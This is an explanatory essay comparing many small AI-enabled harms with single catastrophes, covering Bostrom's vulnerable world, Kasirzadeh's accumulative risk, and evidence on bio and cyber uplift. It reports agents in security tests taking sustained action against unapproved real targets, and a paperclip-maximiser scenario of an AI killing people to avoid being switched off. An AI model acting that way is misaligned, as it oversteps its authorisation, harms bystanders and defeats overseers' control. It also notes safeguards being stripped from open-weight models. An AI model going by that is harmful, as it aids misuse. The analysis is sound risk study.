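# Many small harms or one catastrophe: how AI misuse adds up when everyone has access

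## Two kinds of harm from widely available AI

AI misuse is the deliberate use of artificial intelligence to cause harm. A few years ago, only a small number of people had access to the best systems, so only they could misuse them. Now more than a billion people use AI chatbots, and anyone with an internet connection can download models that are some months behind the best commercial ones.

People who write about the consequences of widely available AI tend to focus on one of two kinds of harm. The first is a rare and devastating attack. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, has argued that technology may eventually give almost any individual the means of mass destruction. The second is a mass of small harms, such as fraud, routine cybercrime and forged documents. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has proposed that harms like these can interact and weaken a society until a modest shock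 causes it to collapse.

A government can spend money on protecting laboratories and power stations from a catastrophic attack, or on fraud investigators and court clerks to deal with many small harms. Which should take priority depends partly on whether small harms can add up to destabilise institutions, and on whether the people who write AI scenarios for government planning neglect such harms.

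### Who can use capable AI

Mass access means that almost anyone can use capable AI, through cheap services or downloadable models. Most people use the services. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026. Advertising helps pay for its free tier. An OpenAI employee quoted in Schwartz's *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (2026) put the figure at 1.2 billion users by early November. Paid access has also become cheap. In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three versions, of which Luna cost a fifth as much as the most capable, Sol. CTV News reported that OpenAI later cut Luna's price by 80 percent, which brought it to about a twenty-fifth of Sol's original price.

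"Almost anyone" still overstates access in much of the world. More than half the population uses leading AI systems in some countries, but less than a tenth does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. (Those figures date from early 2026, when these systems had about 700 million weekly users.) These averages matter less for misuse, though. If one ChatGPT user in 100,000 turned to fraud, that would be 12,000 people, and their victims could live in places where hardly anyone uses AI.

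Downloadable models are harder to police because a company can close a fraudster's chatbot account but can't recall a file from the fraudster's computer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produced, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter a copy. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) give an early example in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*: users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter by removing a few lines of code. Later models have subtler safeguards built in during training, but Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues noted in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that small teams can cheaply remove some of these too.

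How far open-weight models lag behind the best commercial ones depends on the test. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each model's lag from the day a publicly available commercial model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index.

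General indexes may understate how far open models lag, however. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. For cyber skills, which bear more directly on misuse than a general score does, Barry found a lag of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). These figures suggest that a skill that appears in a commercial model today will reach everyone, without the company's controls, in three to ten months.

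An older model can still do damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of GLM 5.3, the open-weight model with the strongest cyber skills. Browser makers sometimes publish a security fix in their source code before users receive the update, and until then attackers can use the fix to find the flaw. GLM 5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack needed only one click from the victim.

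### One act, many acts, one disaster

Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. The definition doesn't specify what counts as harmful. They concede that this is a political matter, so they keep to cases that large parts of society would condemn. In an everyday example, someone has a chatbot write a text message in the style of a bank, sends it to one of the bank's customers and gets the customer's password.

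Aggregate misuse means many small, separate acts of misuse, judged by their combined effect. Thousands of people send messages like that one, and over a year tens of thousands of customers lose a few hundred dollars each. The crimes are mostly old ones. Inside Privacy's account of the International AI Safety Report lists scams, fraud, blackmail and extortion among the criminal uses of AI that the report documents.

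A single catastrophic event is one attack or incident whose harm is very large by itself. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of attackers using AI to knock critical infrastructure offline. Such an attack could leave a region without electricity for two weeks in January. The number of victims doesn't determine which category a harm belongs to. A virus that wipes a million laptops in an afternoon is one event, even if each owner loses little, because one attack caused all the damage.

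Counting acts of misuse is also different from counting harm. Bernardi and colleagues describe the steps that lead from an AI capability to its impact. Someone develops the capability, and it spreads to users, which they call diffusion. Someone then uses it in a harmful way. If the use succeeds, the result is what they call the initial harm, such as a bank customer handing over a password. The impact follows. In this example, it is the money that leaves the account, and the bank can still reduce it by refusing the transfer or compensating the customer.

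Society can intervene to limit harm at each step after diffusion. Suppose AI lets fraudsters send ten times as many messages, but better filters stop nine in ten of those that would once have got through. Customers then lose no more than before. Anderljung and Hazell similarly point out that the language models that write fraudulent messages can also help screen them out. The number of messages sent, or of accounts a company has banned, therefore measures use and doesn't establish impact.

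Economists and insurers start from expected loss when they compare many small losses with one large one. Expected loss is the number of harmful events expected in a year multiplied by the average damage each does. A million frauds a year at $500 each have an expected loss of $500 million, and so does an attack with a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of doing $50 billion of damage.

The difference still matters to whoever has to pay for these losses. The frauds cost roughly the same amount every year, so a bank can build that into its fees. The attack costs nothing in most years and then a century's worth at once. Expected loss also gives every dollar of damage the same weight, whether it falls on a bank with ample reserves or on an understaffed office that is already behind with its work. That is a serious omission when the question is whether institutions can keep functioning.

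### Three things "small harms add up" can mean

In the plainest sense, small harms add up when their total is large. If two million people each lose $500 to fraud in a year, the total is a billion dollars, and a government might reasonably care more about that than about a spectacular attack that does a tenth of the damage. The evidence for such a claim is records of how many people lost money and how much they lost. To show that small harms outweigh catastrophes, the records also have to cover enough time to include some of the rare, very large losses. But a large total doesn't necessarily disable institutions. A rich country can lose billions to fraud while its banks and courts work much as before.

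A different claim is that there are more harmful acts than an institution can process, even if each one does almost no damage. Suppose a benefits office can check 100 applications a day and receives 90 honest ones. If it also receives 10 fakes a day, applicants won't notice a difference. If it receives 30, the backlog grows by 20 a day. After 50 working days, 1,000 applications are unread, most of them from honest people, even if the office has paid nothing to fraudsters.

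Loss records would not show this at all. The evidence has to come from the institution, including how many submissions it receives, how many it can handle, and how waiting times and error rates change when submissions exceed that capacity. The institution may respond by hiring staff, charging a fee, requiring proof of identity or using AI to sort submissions, and if its capacity grows as fast as the number of submissions, the claim fails. Some of these remedies also cause harm. A fee, for example, keeps out poor applicants as well as fake ones, so clearing the backlog does not necessarily mean that harm has been avoided.

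The phrase can also mean that small harms weaken an institution, so that a later shock does more damage. For example, a bank's customers may have put up with years of fraud and slow refunds. The bank is solvent and operating normally, but when a false rumour of bankruptcy spreads, customers who would once have ignored it withdraw their money.

This claim is the hardest to support because it requires knowing how the same shock would have affected the same institution if it had been stronger. The closest substitutes are a comparison with similar institutions that had different histories and met the same shock, or a record of trust or reserves falling beforehand, with some reason to think the fall made the damage worse. Without such evidence, people can say that any institution that collapsed was already weak.

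Small, frequent harms might instead make a society more resilient, because they can teach people what to guard against. Bernardi and colleagues describe resilience as a society's capacity to adapt, and they cite the history of pedestrian accidents in the United Kingdom, which rose and later fell, in part because of speed limits and safety campaigns. Similarly, a bank that has fought off fraud for ten years may be better defended against a serious attack than one that hasn't. Whether repeated harm weakens or strengthens an institution probably depends on how quickly it recovers between harms, and on whether anyone there has the time and money to learn from them.

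Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A national fraud total doesn't show whether institutions are overloaded. A court's two-year backlog is a problem, but it doesn't by itself show that the next crisis will hit the court harder. A large total matters for the stability of institutions only if it is large relative to whoever has to absorb it, since a loss that would barely affect a big economy could ruin a small one. Each case below, from Bostrom's thought experiment to a survey of 272 experts, needs checking against all three claims separately.

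### What planners do with scenarios

A scenario set is a group of contrasting stories about the future, published together so that planners can test their plans against each one. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five. In "Slow Burn", AI progress slows and causes less disruption than people expected. In "Take-Off", AI comes to outperform experts at almost every mental task. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), produced for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains another five.

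A forecast is a prediction, often with a probability, that anyone can check afterwards, whereas a set of scenarios doesn't commit to what will happen. The Government Office for Science warns that its scenarios are not predictions, gives them no likelihoods and expects the real future to mix elements of several. It also leaves out any UK government response so that officials can test their own policies against each scenario. The purpose is to find plans that would work in very different circumstances, including ones nobody thinks especially likely.

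Any such set is heavily selected. For its first set, developed in 2023, the office picked five major uncertainties about AI, such as how capable it would become and who would have access to it, and gave each two extreme outcomes. That makes 32 possible combinations. The team discarded the inconsistent ones, which left 13, and then asked experts to vote for the five most diverse and informative. The 2026 set has six uncertainties, including how effectively malicious actors will exploit AI.

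The choice of scenarios matters because officials then use them to test policies. *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024), a template the UK government offers its officials, is a grid with policy options down the side and scenarios along the top. In each box, the official marks the policy as robust, in need of modification, or unworkable. Suppose a department wants to move all its benefit applications online, and none of its scenarios includes a flood of machine-written claims. The plan could be marked robust in every column, and nothing in the grid would show that a danger was missing. Because the scenarios aren't predictions, later events can't prove them wrong as they could a forecast.

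The scenario writers deserve only limited blame for this omission. Five stories about the whole future of AI have to leave out nearly everything, and the Government Office for Science urges policy teams to write more detailed versions for their own fields. A benefits department could add a flood of false claims to its version. One harm missing from one set of scenarios is weak evidence of neglect. The evidence would be stronger if several sets included a catastrophic attack but left out the flood of false claims, or mentioned fraud only in passing, with no effect on how the story turns out.

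## One attack by anyone: Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* came out in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and AI plays only a small part in it. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

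To illustrate a black ball, Bostrom imagines a history in which people could easily make nuclear weapons from a battery, some metal and some glass. In reality, after the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. These are so hard to produce that only nine states had nuclear weapons in 2019.

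Szilard tries to keep the discovery secret. He can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and anyone he tells might talk. If the US government bans nuclear physics, students who lose their places wonder what the secret is, and some of them work it out. Eventually people start destroying cities, for ransom, for revenge or to see what happens. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, governments then confiscate glass and batteries, and enforce the ban with informants, constant monitoring and executions on the spot. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody left can build a bomb.

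Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features. States can't watch people closely enough to stop nearly every serious crime before it happens. No world body can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely, so that many act out of self-interest and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

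Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world economic output of more than 50 percent that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 flu together killed less than half that share of humanity. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

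### One attacker, hundreds, or nearly everyone

The paper sorts vulnerabilities into four types. Type 1 appears twice in the table below because some versions need a single attacker and others need hundreds.

| Type | Bostrom's example | Who causes the devastation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Moderately easy bio-doom": five semi-skilled people can, with a year's work, release an agent that kills billions | One small group |
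| 1 | "Easy nukes": one person can destroy a city | Hundreds of people, acting separately |
| 2a | "Safe first strike": a state that launches its nuclear weapons first escapes serious retaliation | One or a few powerful states |
| 2b | "Worse global warming": the climate is several times more sensitive to emissions than it really is | A great many ordinary people, each doing slight damage |
| 0 | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet | Scientists who meant no harm |

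The danger in "easy nukes" therefore comes mainly from many attacks rather than one. Civilisation would survive one bomb destroying one city, but hundreds of people would each want to do it, and they wouldn't need to coordinate. This isn't aggregate misuse, because each attack is a catastrophe by itself. Cases like "bio-doom" are the only ones where civilisation's survival depends on whether a single person or group succeeds.

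The paper also covers small acts that add up, which Bostrom calls Type 2b. He defines this as a level of technology at which a great many people have incentives to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is devastation. He imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a fraction of their yearly income, but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 percent might tempt half the world. Under the same type, he says that an invention that made criminal enterprises much easier to scale up, or more damaging to society, might create a vulnerability.

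AI-assisted fraud fits this description only loosely. Type 2b relies on motives that nearly everyone has, such as money and convenience, but most people wouldn't defraud a stranger even if it paid. Fraud would also have to halve the world economy for a decade to count as devastation, and a country's banks or courts could stop working properly long before that.

The remedies also differ. A state fighting climate change can punish polluters afterwards, because emissions take time to build up, and it can tolerate a few who escape punishment. If a single pathogen release could kill billions, the state has to stop every attempt in advance.

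### The chance of at least one success

When many people can each take an action independently, Bostrom notes, the probability that somebody takes it approaches one as their number grows. A short formula shows how quickly. Suppose N people have access to a technology, and each has the same probability p of attempting and achieving mass harm in a given year. The probability that a particular person doesn't do so is 1 − p. If people act independently, the probability that none of them does is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − p)^N. The probability of at least one success in the year is therefore:

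1 − (1 − p)^N

If there are 100 million users (fewer than a tenth of the number who use ChatGPT each week) and p is one in 100 million, the probability of at least one success is about 63 percent a year. It is less than 100 percent because an average of one success a year includes some years with none and others with two or three. If p is one in a billion, the probability drops to about 9.5 percent a year, but it still reaches 63 percent over ten years.

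When p is small, the danger depends on N multiplied by p, the expected number of successes. A thousand specialists who each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding are as dangerous as those 100 million users. Adding users therefore increases the danger only if the new users have some real chance of succeeding. If AI gave laboratory advice to a billion people without laboratories, N would grow enormously but the danger would barely increase.

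### What p is made of

Very few people want to commit mass murder. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so if it were easy, and that no threat of punishment would deter them, but he doesn't derive this figure from data. If the share were exactly one in a million, 100 million users would include 100 such people. If each of them had a 1 percent chance of succeeding in a given year, p would average one in 100 million across all users, as in the first calculation. If each had a 0.1 percent chance, the average would be one in a billion.

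Bostrom suggests that halving the number of such people would lower the risk from Type 1 technologies by only perhaps 5 or 10 percent, because for many of these technologies the remaining half would be more than enough to cause a catastrophe.

The people able to carry out a catastrophic attack may not be the ones who want to. A virologist with ten years of training has a career to lose, and a person who wants revenge on the world may not be able to run an experiment. But some organised groups have had both money and intent, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda each tried to get nuclear and biological weapons. AI would be most dangerous if it gave people with that intent the skill they lacked.

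Even with good advice, a group also has to do the physical work of making a weapon. Suppose AI raises a group's chance of getting the plan right from 10 to 90 percent, but the group has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing the physical work. Its overall chance of success rises ninefold, from 1 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000, but it will still almost certainly fail.

The assumption of independence is wrong too, because users share the same models and methods. Suppose that in half of all years some method works and p is two in 100 million, while in the other half nothing works and p is zero. The average is still one in 100 million, but the successes fall in fewer years. The chance of at least one success in a given year drops from 63 to 43 percent, while the chance of two or more rises from 26 to 30 percent. Defence can create the same kind of dependence, since one security update or vaccine can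 defeat many attackers at once.

### Evidence on biology

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind added safeguards to new models in 2025 because of biological and chemical risks, according to the International AI Safety Report. The developers didn't have proof that their models could help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, but they couldn't rule it out.

Models do very well on tests of relevant knowledge. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Uplift studies come closer to measuring danger because they compare how well people do a task with AI and with the internet alone. Research on real weapons could break laws or treaties, so scientists often use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Early studies found small effects or none, but they had few participants. A later one found that AI without its usual safeguards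 gave substantial help with proxy tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Stronger models have since replaced the models tested in all these studies.

Specialised biological AI tools, which scientists use to design proteins and other molecules, have fewer controls than chatbots. The International AI Safety Report cites a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3 percent had any safeguards. In another study, researchers used a biological AI model to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, though it infects bacteria, not people.

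These results mostly concern ability, and novices still have to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out complex procedures. Defenders can make that harder by screening orders for synthetic DNA, and can limit the damage from an attack with better disease surveillance and antiviral drugs.

Nobody has a reliable way to convert a test score into a probability of attack. Experts also disagree about whether AI mainly makes existing specialists more efficient or lets novices do what they couldn't before. In terms of the formula, they disagree about whether AI raises p for a few thousand people or for hundreds of millions.

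### Evidence on cyberattacks

A hacker doesn't need a laboratory, so an AI that can do the technical work removes a larger share of the obstacles. But in early 2026, AI systems still could not reliably carry out long attacks alone, according to the International AI Safety Report, quoted in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*. They lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors.

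That finding was soon out of date. In April, the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models, announced that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human 20 hours. The simulated company was small and had weak defences, so the institute built harder networks.

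The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, without human help. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

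The test conditions favoured the models, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. The AI Security Institute had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on.

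Each condition affects a different part of p. Members of the public do face the safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But this protection may be temporary. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind on cyber skills, as Barry found, anyone will be able to download a model as skilled as Astra by the middle of 2027, and some users will be able to remove its safeguards.

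The missing security team is harder to adjust for. Fifteen hours gives real defenders time to notice an intruder, but many organisations have nobody watching overnight. Breaking into a company's network is also not catastrophic by itself. To black out a region for two weeks, an attacker would have to get from the office network to the equipment that controls the power supply, and then stop engineers from restoring power.

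Tests on real products show clearer limits. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested whether models could find unknown flaws in software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the challenges rated "Hard", up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

### What has happened outside tests

Criminals and state-linked hackers already use AI in attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen such attacks increase since September. The agency attributes lower costs for attackers largely to widely available hacking software, combined with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. But it found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that their tools gave them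 nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. So far, mass access has mainly led to more of the usual attacks, carried out faster, which is closer to aggregate misuse than to Bostrom's scenario of one person causing mass destruction.

The effect on defence is less clear. Software makers are using AI to find and fix flaws at record rates. In one month in autumn 2026, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attackers exploiting flaws, though they expected many more incidents soon. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the same agency, thinks attacks will grow because attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much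 more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his view along with several cases from summer 2026 in which AI models reached real systems during security tests.

The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes another such case, in which agents took sustained action against real people and organisations that the testers had not approved as targets. Incidents like these confirm that the models' skills work outside simulations. But they aren't misuse, because nobody asked the models to attack those targets, and they don't show how many people would ask for such attacks.

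The International AI Safety Report's evidence on biological weapons comes from tests and studies. The report describes no case in which someone used AI to carry out a biological attack. Governments often classify information about such weapons, so the public record may be incomplete.

### Should governments put catastrophe first?

The main argument for doing so is that some mistakes are permanent. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, point out that after an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity could never recover its full potential, nobody could learn from the error and build better safeguards. By contrast, a bank that loses money to a new kind of fraud can change its procedures the following week. Some researchers conclude that preventing very unlikely but extreme events deserves priority alongside work on present harms.

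This argument applies fully to only a small part of the disasters people call catastrophic. Grey and Segerie themselves call a disaster catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of humanity but allows eventual recovery. The survivors of such a disaster can learn from it. Even in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, the loss of the first few cities would probably create strong public support for drastic measures. When a single attack could kill billions, there may be no smaller attack beforehand to serve as a warning.

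Bostrom also argues that a dangerous discovery might spread within days, while a surveillance system that could stop people from using it would take years to build. A government that waits for clear proof of the danger may therefore act too late.

Critics can reply that nobody has measured p. Expert surveys can only collect guesses about it, and a few years without a successful attack are fairly good evidence only against high rates. If successful attacks averaged one a year, the chance of seeing none in three years would be 5 percent, but if they averaged one a decade, it would be 74 percent. And if models improve during those years, the early years become a poor guide to what comes next.

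How much this ignorance matters depends on the cost of the precaution. Suppose screening DNA orders costs $1 billion a year and halves the chance of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage. Screening then pays for itself if the yearly chance of catastrophe without it is above 1 in 5,000. A government could reasonably pay for screening without knowing p very well.

Bostrom's most drastic remedy is a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers intervene if they see someone preparing an attack. At the $140 a person that he suggests, watching 8 billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. Even if the system were certain to prevent the same $10 trillion catastrophe, the yearly chance of that catastrophe would have to be above 11 percent to justify the expense on that ground alone. Bostrom thinks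 the system might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime. He also warns that it could help despotic governments suppress rebellion, and he doesn't claim that the benefits would outweigh that danger.

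## Harms that weaken society step by step: Kasirzadeh's hypothesis

In Bostrom's "easy nukes" example, every attack destroys a city. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes how civilisation could collapse after a long series of much smaller harms.

She contrasts two hypotheses about how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event. Her main example is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which someone tells a superintelligent AI to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI seizes the world's resources to do so and kills the people who might switch it off. On the accumulative hypothesis, less severe disruptions build up over time and weaken society, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which humanity can't recover. This could happen without superintelligence, through many ordinary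 AI systems that each do limited damage.

### How a local failure spreads

Kasirzadeh bases the argument on systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A power grid illustrates the stages she describes. When one station fails, its load shifts to neighbouring stations. Some of these overload and shut down, which puts more strain on the rest. Past a certain point the whole grid goes dark, even though the first failure was small.

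She applies the same reasoning to economic, political and military systems. Suppose a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. This is a reinforcing feedback loop, in which each round makes the next one worse. Other loops dampen a problem, as when a bank responds to fraud by tightening its checks. The accumulative hypothesis requires the reinforcing loops to outweigh the dampening ones. Kasirzadeh supposes they will, because a society loses some of its ability to correct itself as the damage builds.

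### The perfect storm of 2040

Her illustrative scenario is set in 2040 and is called "perfect storm MISTER", after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Fake videos and misinformation have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals steal identities through household devices and use networks of hijacked devices to attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Citizens censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth.

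Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids across three continents. Billions of people lose electricity, and already unstable financial markets crash. Riots follow. After years of disinformation, people are too divided and distrustful to work together to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

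The earlier harms matter here mostly because they make the blackout harder to recover from. But the blackout is a strange choice of trigger, because Kasirzadeh writes in the introduction that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a weakened society. An attack that blacks out three continents would be a catastrophe even for a healthy one, so the scenario doesn't show how much difference the years of accumulated harm made. A two-day blackout in one region would have been a better trigger, since a healthy society would clearly survive it.

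Much of the scenario isn't misuse. A criminal who hacks a stranger's refrigerator to steal an identity is misusing AI, but a company that replaces its accountants with software usually isn't. Even if the accumulative hypothesis is true, all the misuse combined might contribute only a little to the collapse.

### What she supports and what she stipulates

Kasirzadeh has evidence for the first steps. She cites research on the 2003 blackouts in North America and Europe, and on how a failure in one network can bring down another that depends on it. Several of the harms already exist in milder forms. Greek authorities ran a phone-hacking campaign against opposition politicians, and Poland used the spyware Pegasus against civil society groups. Researchers at a drug company have also examined whether machine learning could help design chemicals similar to the nerve agent VX.

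Kasirzadeh stipulates the later steps. She doesn't derive the figures for lost jobs or concentrated wealth from a forecast. She also assumes that all these harms get worse during the same years, that they reinforce one another more than they provoke effective countermeasures, and that the resulting collapse is permanent. She doesn't specify how much accumulated damage would be critical, and her diagram of the decline has no units of time. This is legitimate in a thought experiment, which is meant to describe a possible causal route but can't show that the route is likely.

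### Why the recovery rate matters

A small model with invented numbers illustrates the central mechanism. Suppose a society's resilience is a number from 0 to 100. Each month, harms reduce it, and then the society regains up to 10 points. A shock that reduces resilience to 0 breaks the society.

If harms remove 8 points a month, resilience drops to 92 and returns to 100 before the next month begins. If they remove 12, resilience falls by a net 2 points a month and reaches 50 after 25 months. A 60-point shock at the start would have left the society with 40 points, but after 25 months the same shock breaks it.

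The same decline can happen without any increase in harm. If harms still remove 8 points a month but the society can regain only 6, perhaps because experienced staff have left, it also has a net loss of 2 points a month.

| Harm per month | Most it can regain per month | Resilience after 25 months | Effect of a shock of 60 |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 8 | 10 | 100 | Survives with 40 |
| 12 | 10 | 50 | Breaks |
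| 8 | 6 | 50 | Breaks |
| 12 | 12 | 100 | Survives with 40 |

The recovery rate therefore matters as much as the harm. Raising recovery from 10 to 12 would protect this society as well as cutting harms from 12 to 10. Total harm is a poor guide to danger. Ten years of harms at 8 points a month add up to 960 points and leave resilience intact. Harms at 12 points a month for 25 months add up to only 300 points but halve it.

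The size of the shock needed to break the society depends on how long the decline has lasted. A shock of 60 is not modest on a scale of 100. For a shock of 10 to be enough, the decline would have to continue for 45 months without anyone stopping it.

### Harms that make each other worse

In the model, harms add together. Bales, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025) that real harms might do more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. A polycrisis is a set of crises that interact in this way. The argument consists of three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, their interaction will make matters much worse, and the result will be an existential catastrophe.

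The second claim depends mainly on harms that reduce a society's capacity to deal with other harms. Suppose two harms each lower a society's resilience by 5 points a month. A society that can regain 10 points a month will cope. But if one of the harms also reduces recovery to 8 points a month, resilience starts to fall by 2 points a month, even though neither harm has grown.

Bales suggests several ways this could happen. Dealing with attacks uses up money and staff that other problems need, much as Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks. Frequent disasters can exhaust people's willingness to respond, which researchers call disaster fatigue. Disinformation can prevent people from agreeing on what the problem is. If AI increases unemployment and inequality, the resulting unrest could weaken the state. Rich people with private hospitals and gated communities may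 have less reason to fix these problems.

Bales argues only that an AI polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve study, and he compares the exercise to NASA engineers asking how a space mission could fail. He deliberately sets aside the possibility that AI will help cyber defenders more than attackers. He also notes that interactions can be beneficial, since a dramatic accident might lead to rules that prevent other harms. He therefore identifies ways for harms to compound, but leaves open whether these will outweigh the useful responses that harms provoke.

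### Surviving without superintelligence

The distinction between decisive and accumulative risk also affects what counts as safe. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne set out four ways humanity might survive AI. Technical barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful systems arrive, their goals might not lead them to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

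Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, replies in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) that this account assumes decisive risk. Technical barriers that prevent a superintelligence from existing would remove the danger it poses, but not the danger that less capable systems used throughout government, business and the armed forces will gradually make those institutions fragile.

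Her model case is a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks reduced the cash they held in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from others, so the system kept working and the shortages didn't lead to stricter rules. Once reserves were too low across the system, a shock could spread from bank to bank. Accumulative risk may similarly give no warning to a society that waits for a bad accident before it acts, because nothing dramatic happens until the system is already fragile. Vredenburgh therefore recommends monitoring and stress tests, in which regulators calculate whether an institution would survive a hypothetical shock.

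She also doubts that the precautionary principle would help. This is, roughly, the rule that we should avoid actions that carry a significant chance of very serious harm. Suppose a regulator reviews AI products one at a time. Each adds very little risk and brings some benefit, so the regulator approves it, even if the principle would require rejecting all of them as a group.

### Don't societies adapt?

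People notice when things go wrong and respond. Suppose that, in the model, harms stay at 12 a month but the society learns from them, so the amount of resilience it can regain rises by 0.2 points every month. Resilience falls to 89 after ten months and then climbs back to 100.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh's scenario because society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Societies have often fought back against disruptive technology, from the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812 to the American screenwriters who demanded limits on AI in 2023. Jedlička says that Kasirzadeh includes only feedback that reinforces risks. This is slightly unfair, since her diagram allows for partial recoveries and she discusses the point at which dampening feedback fails, but she doesn't explain why it should fail.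 Resistance isn't always stabilising, and Jedlička himself expects it to lead to conflict, possibly violent.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) acknowledges that industries such as aviation and medicine have learned to manage their hazards. With AI, the outcome depends on whether institutions adapt in time. Jedlička also warns of survivorship bias. Only societies that coped survived to write history, so their record may make adaptation look easier than it is.

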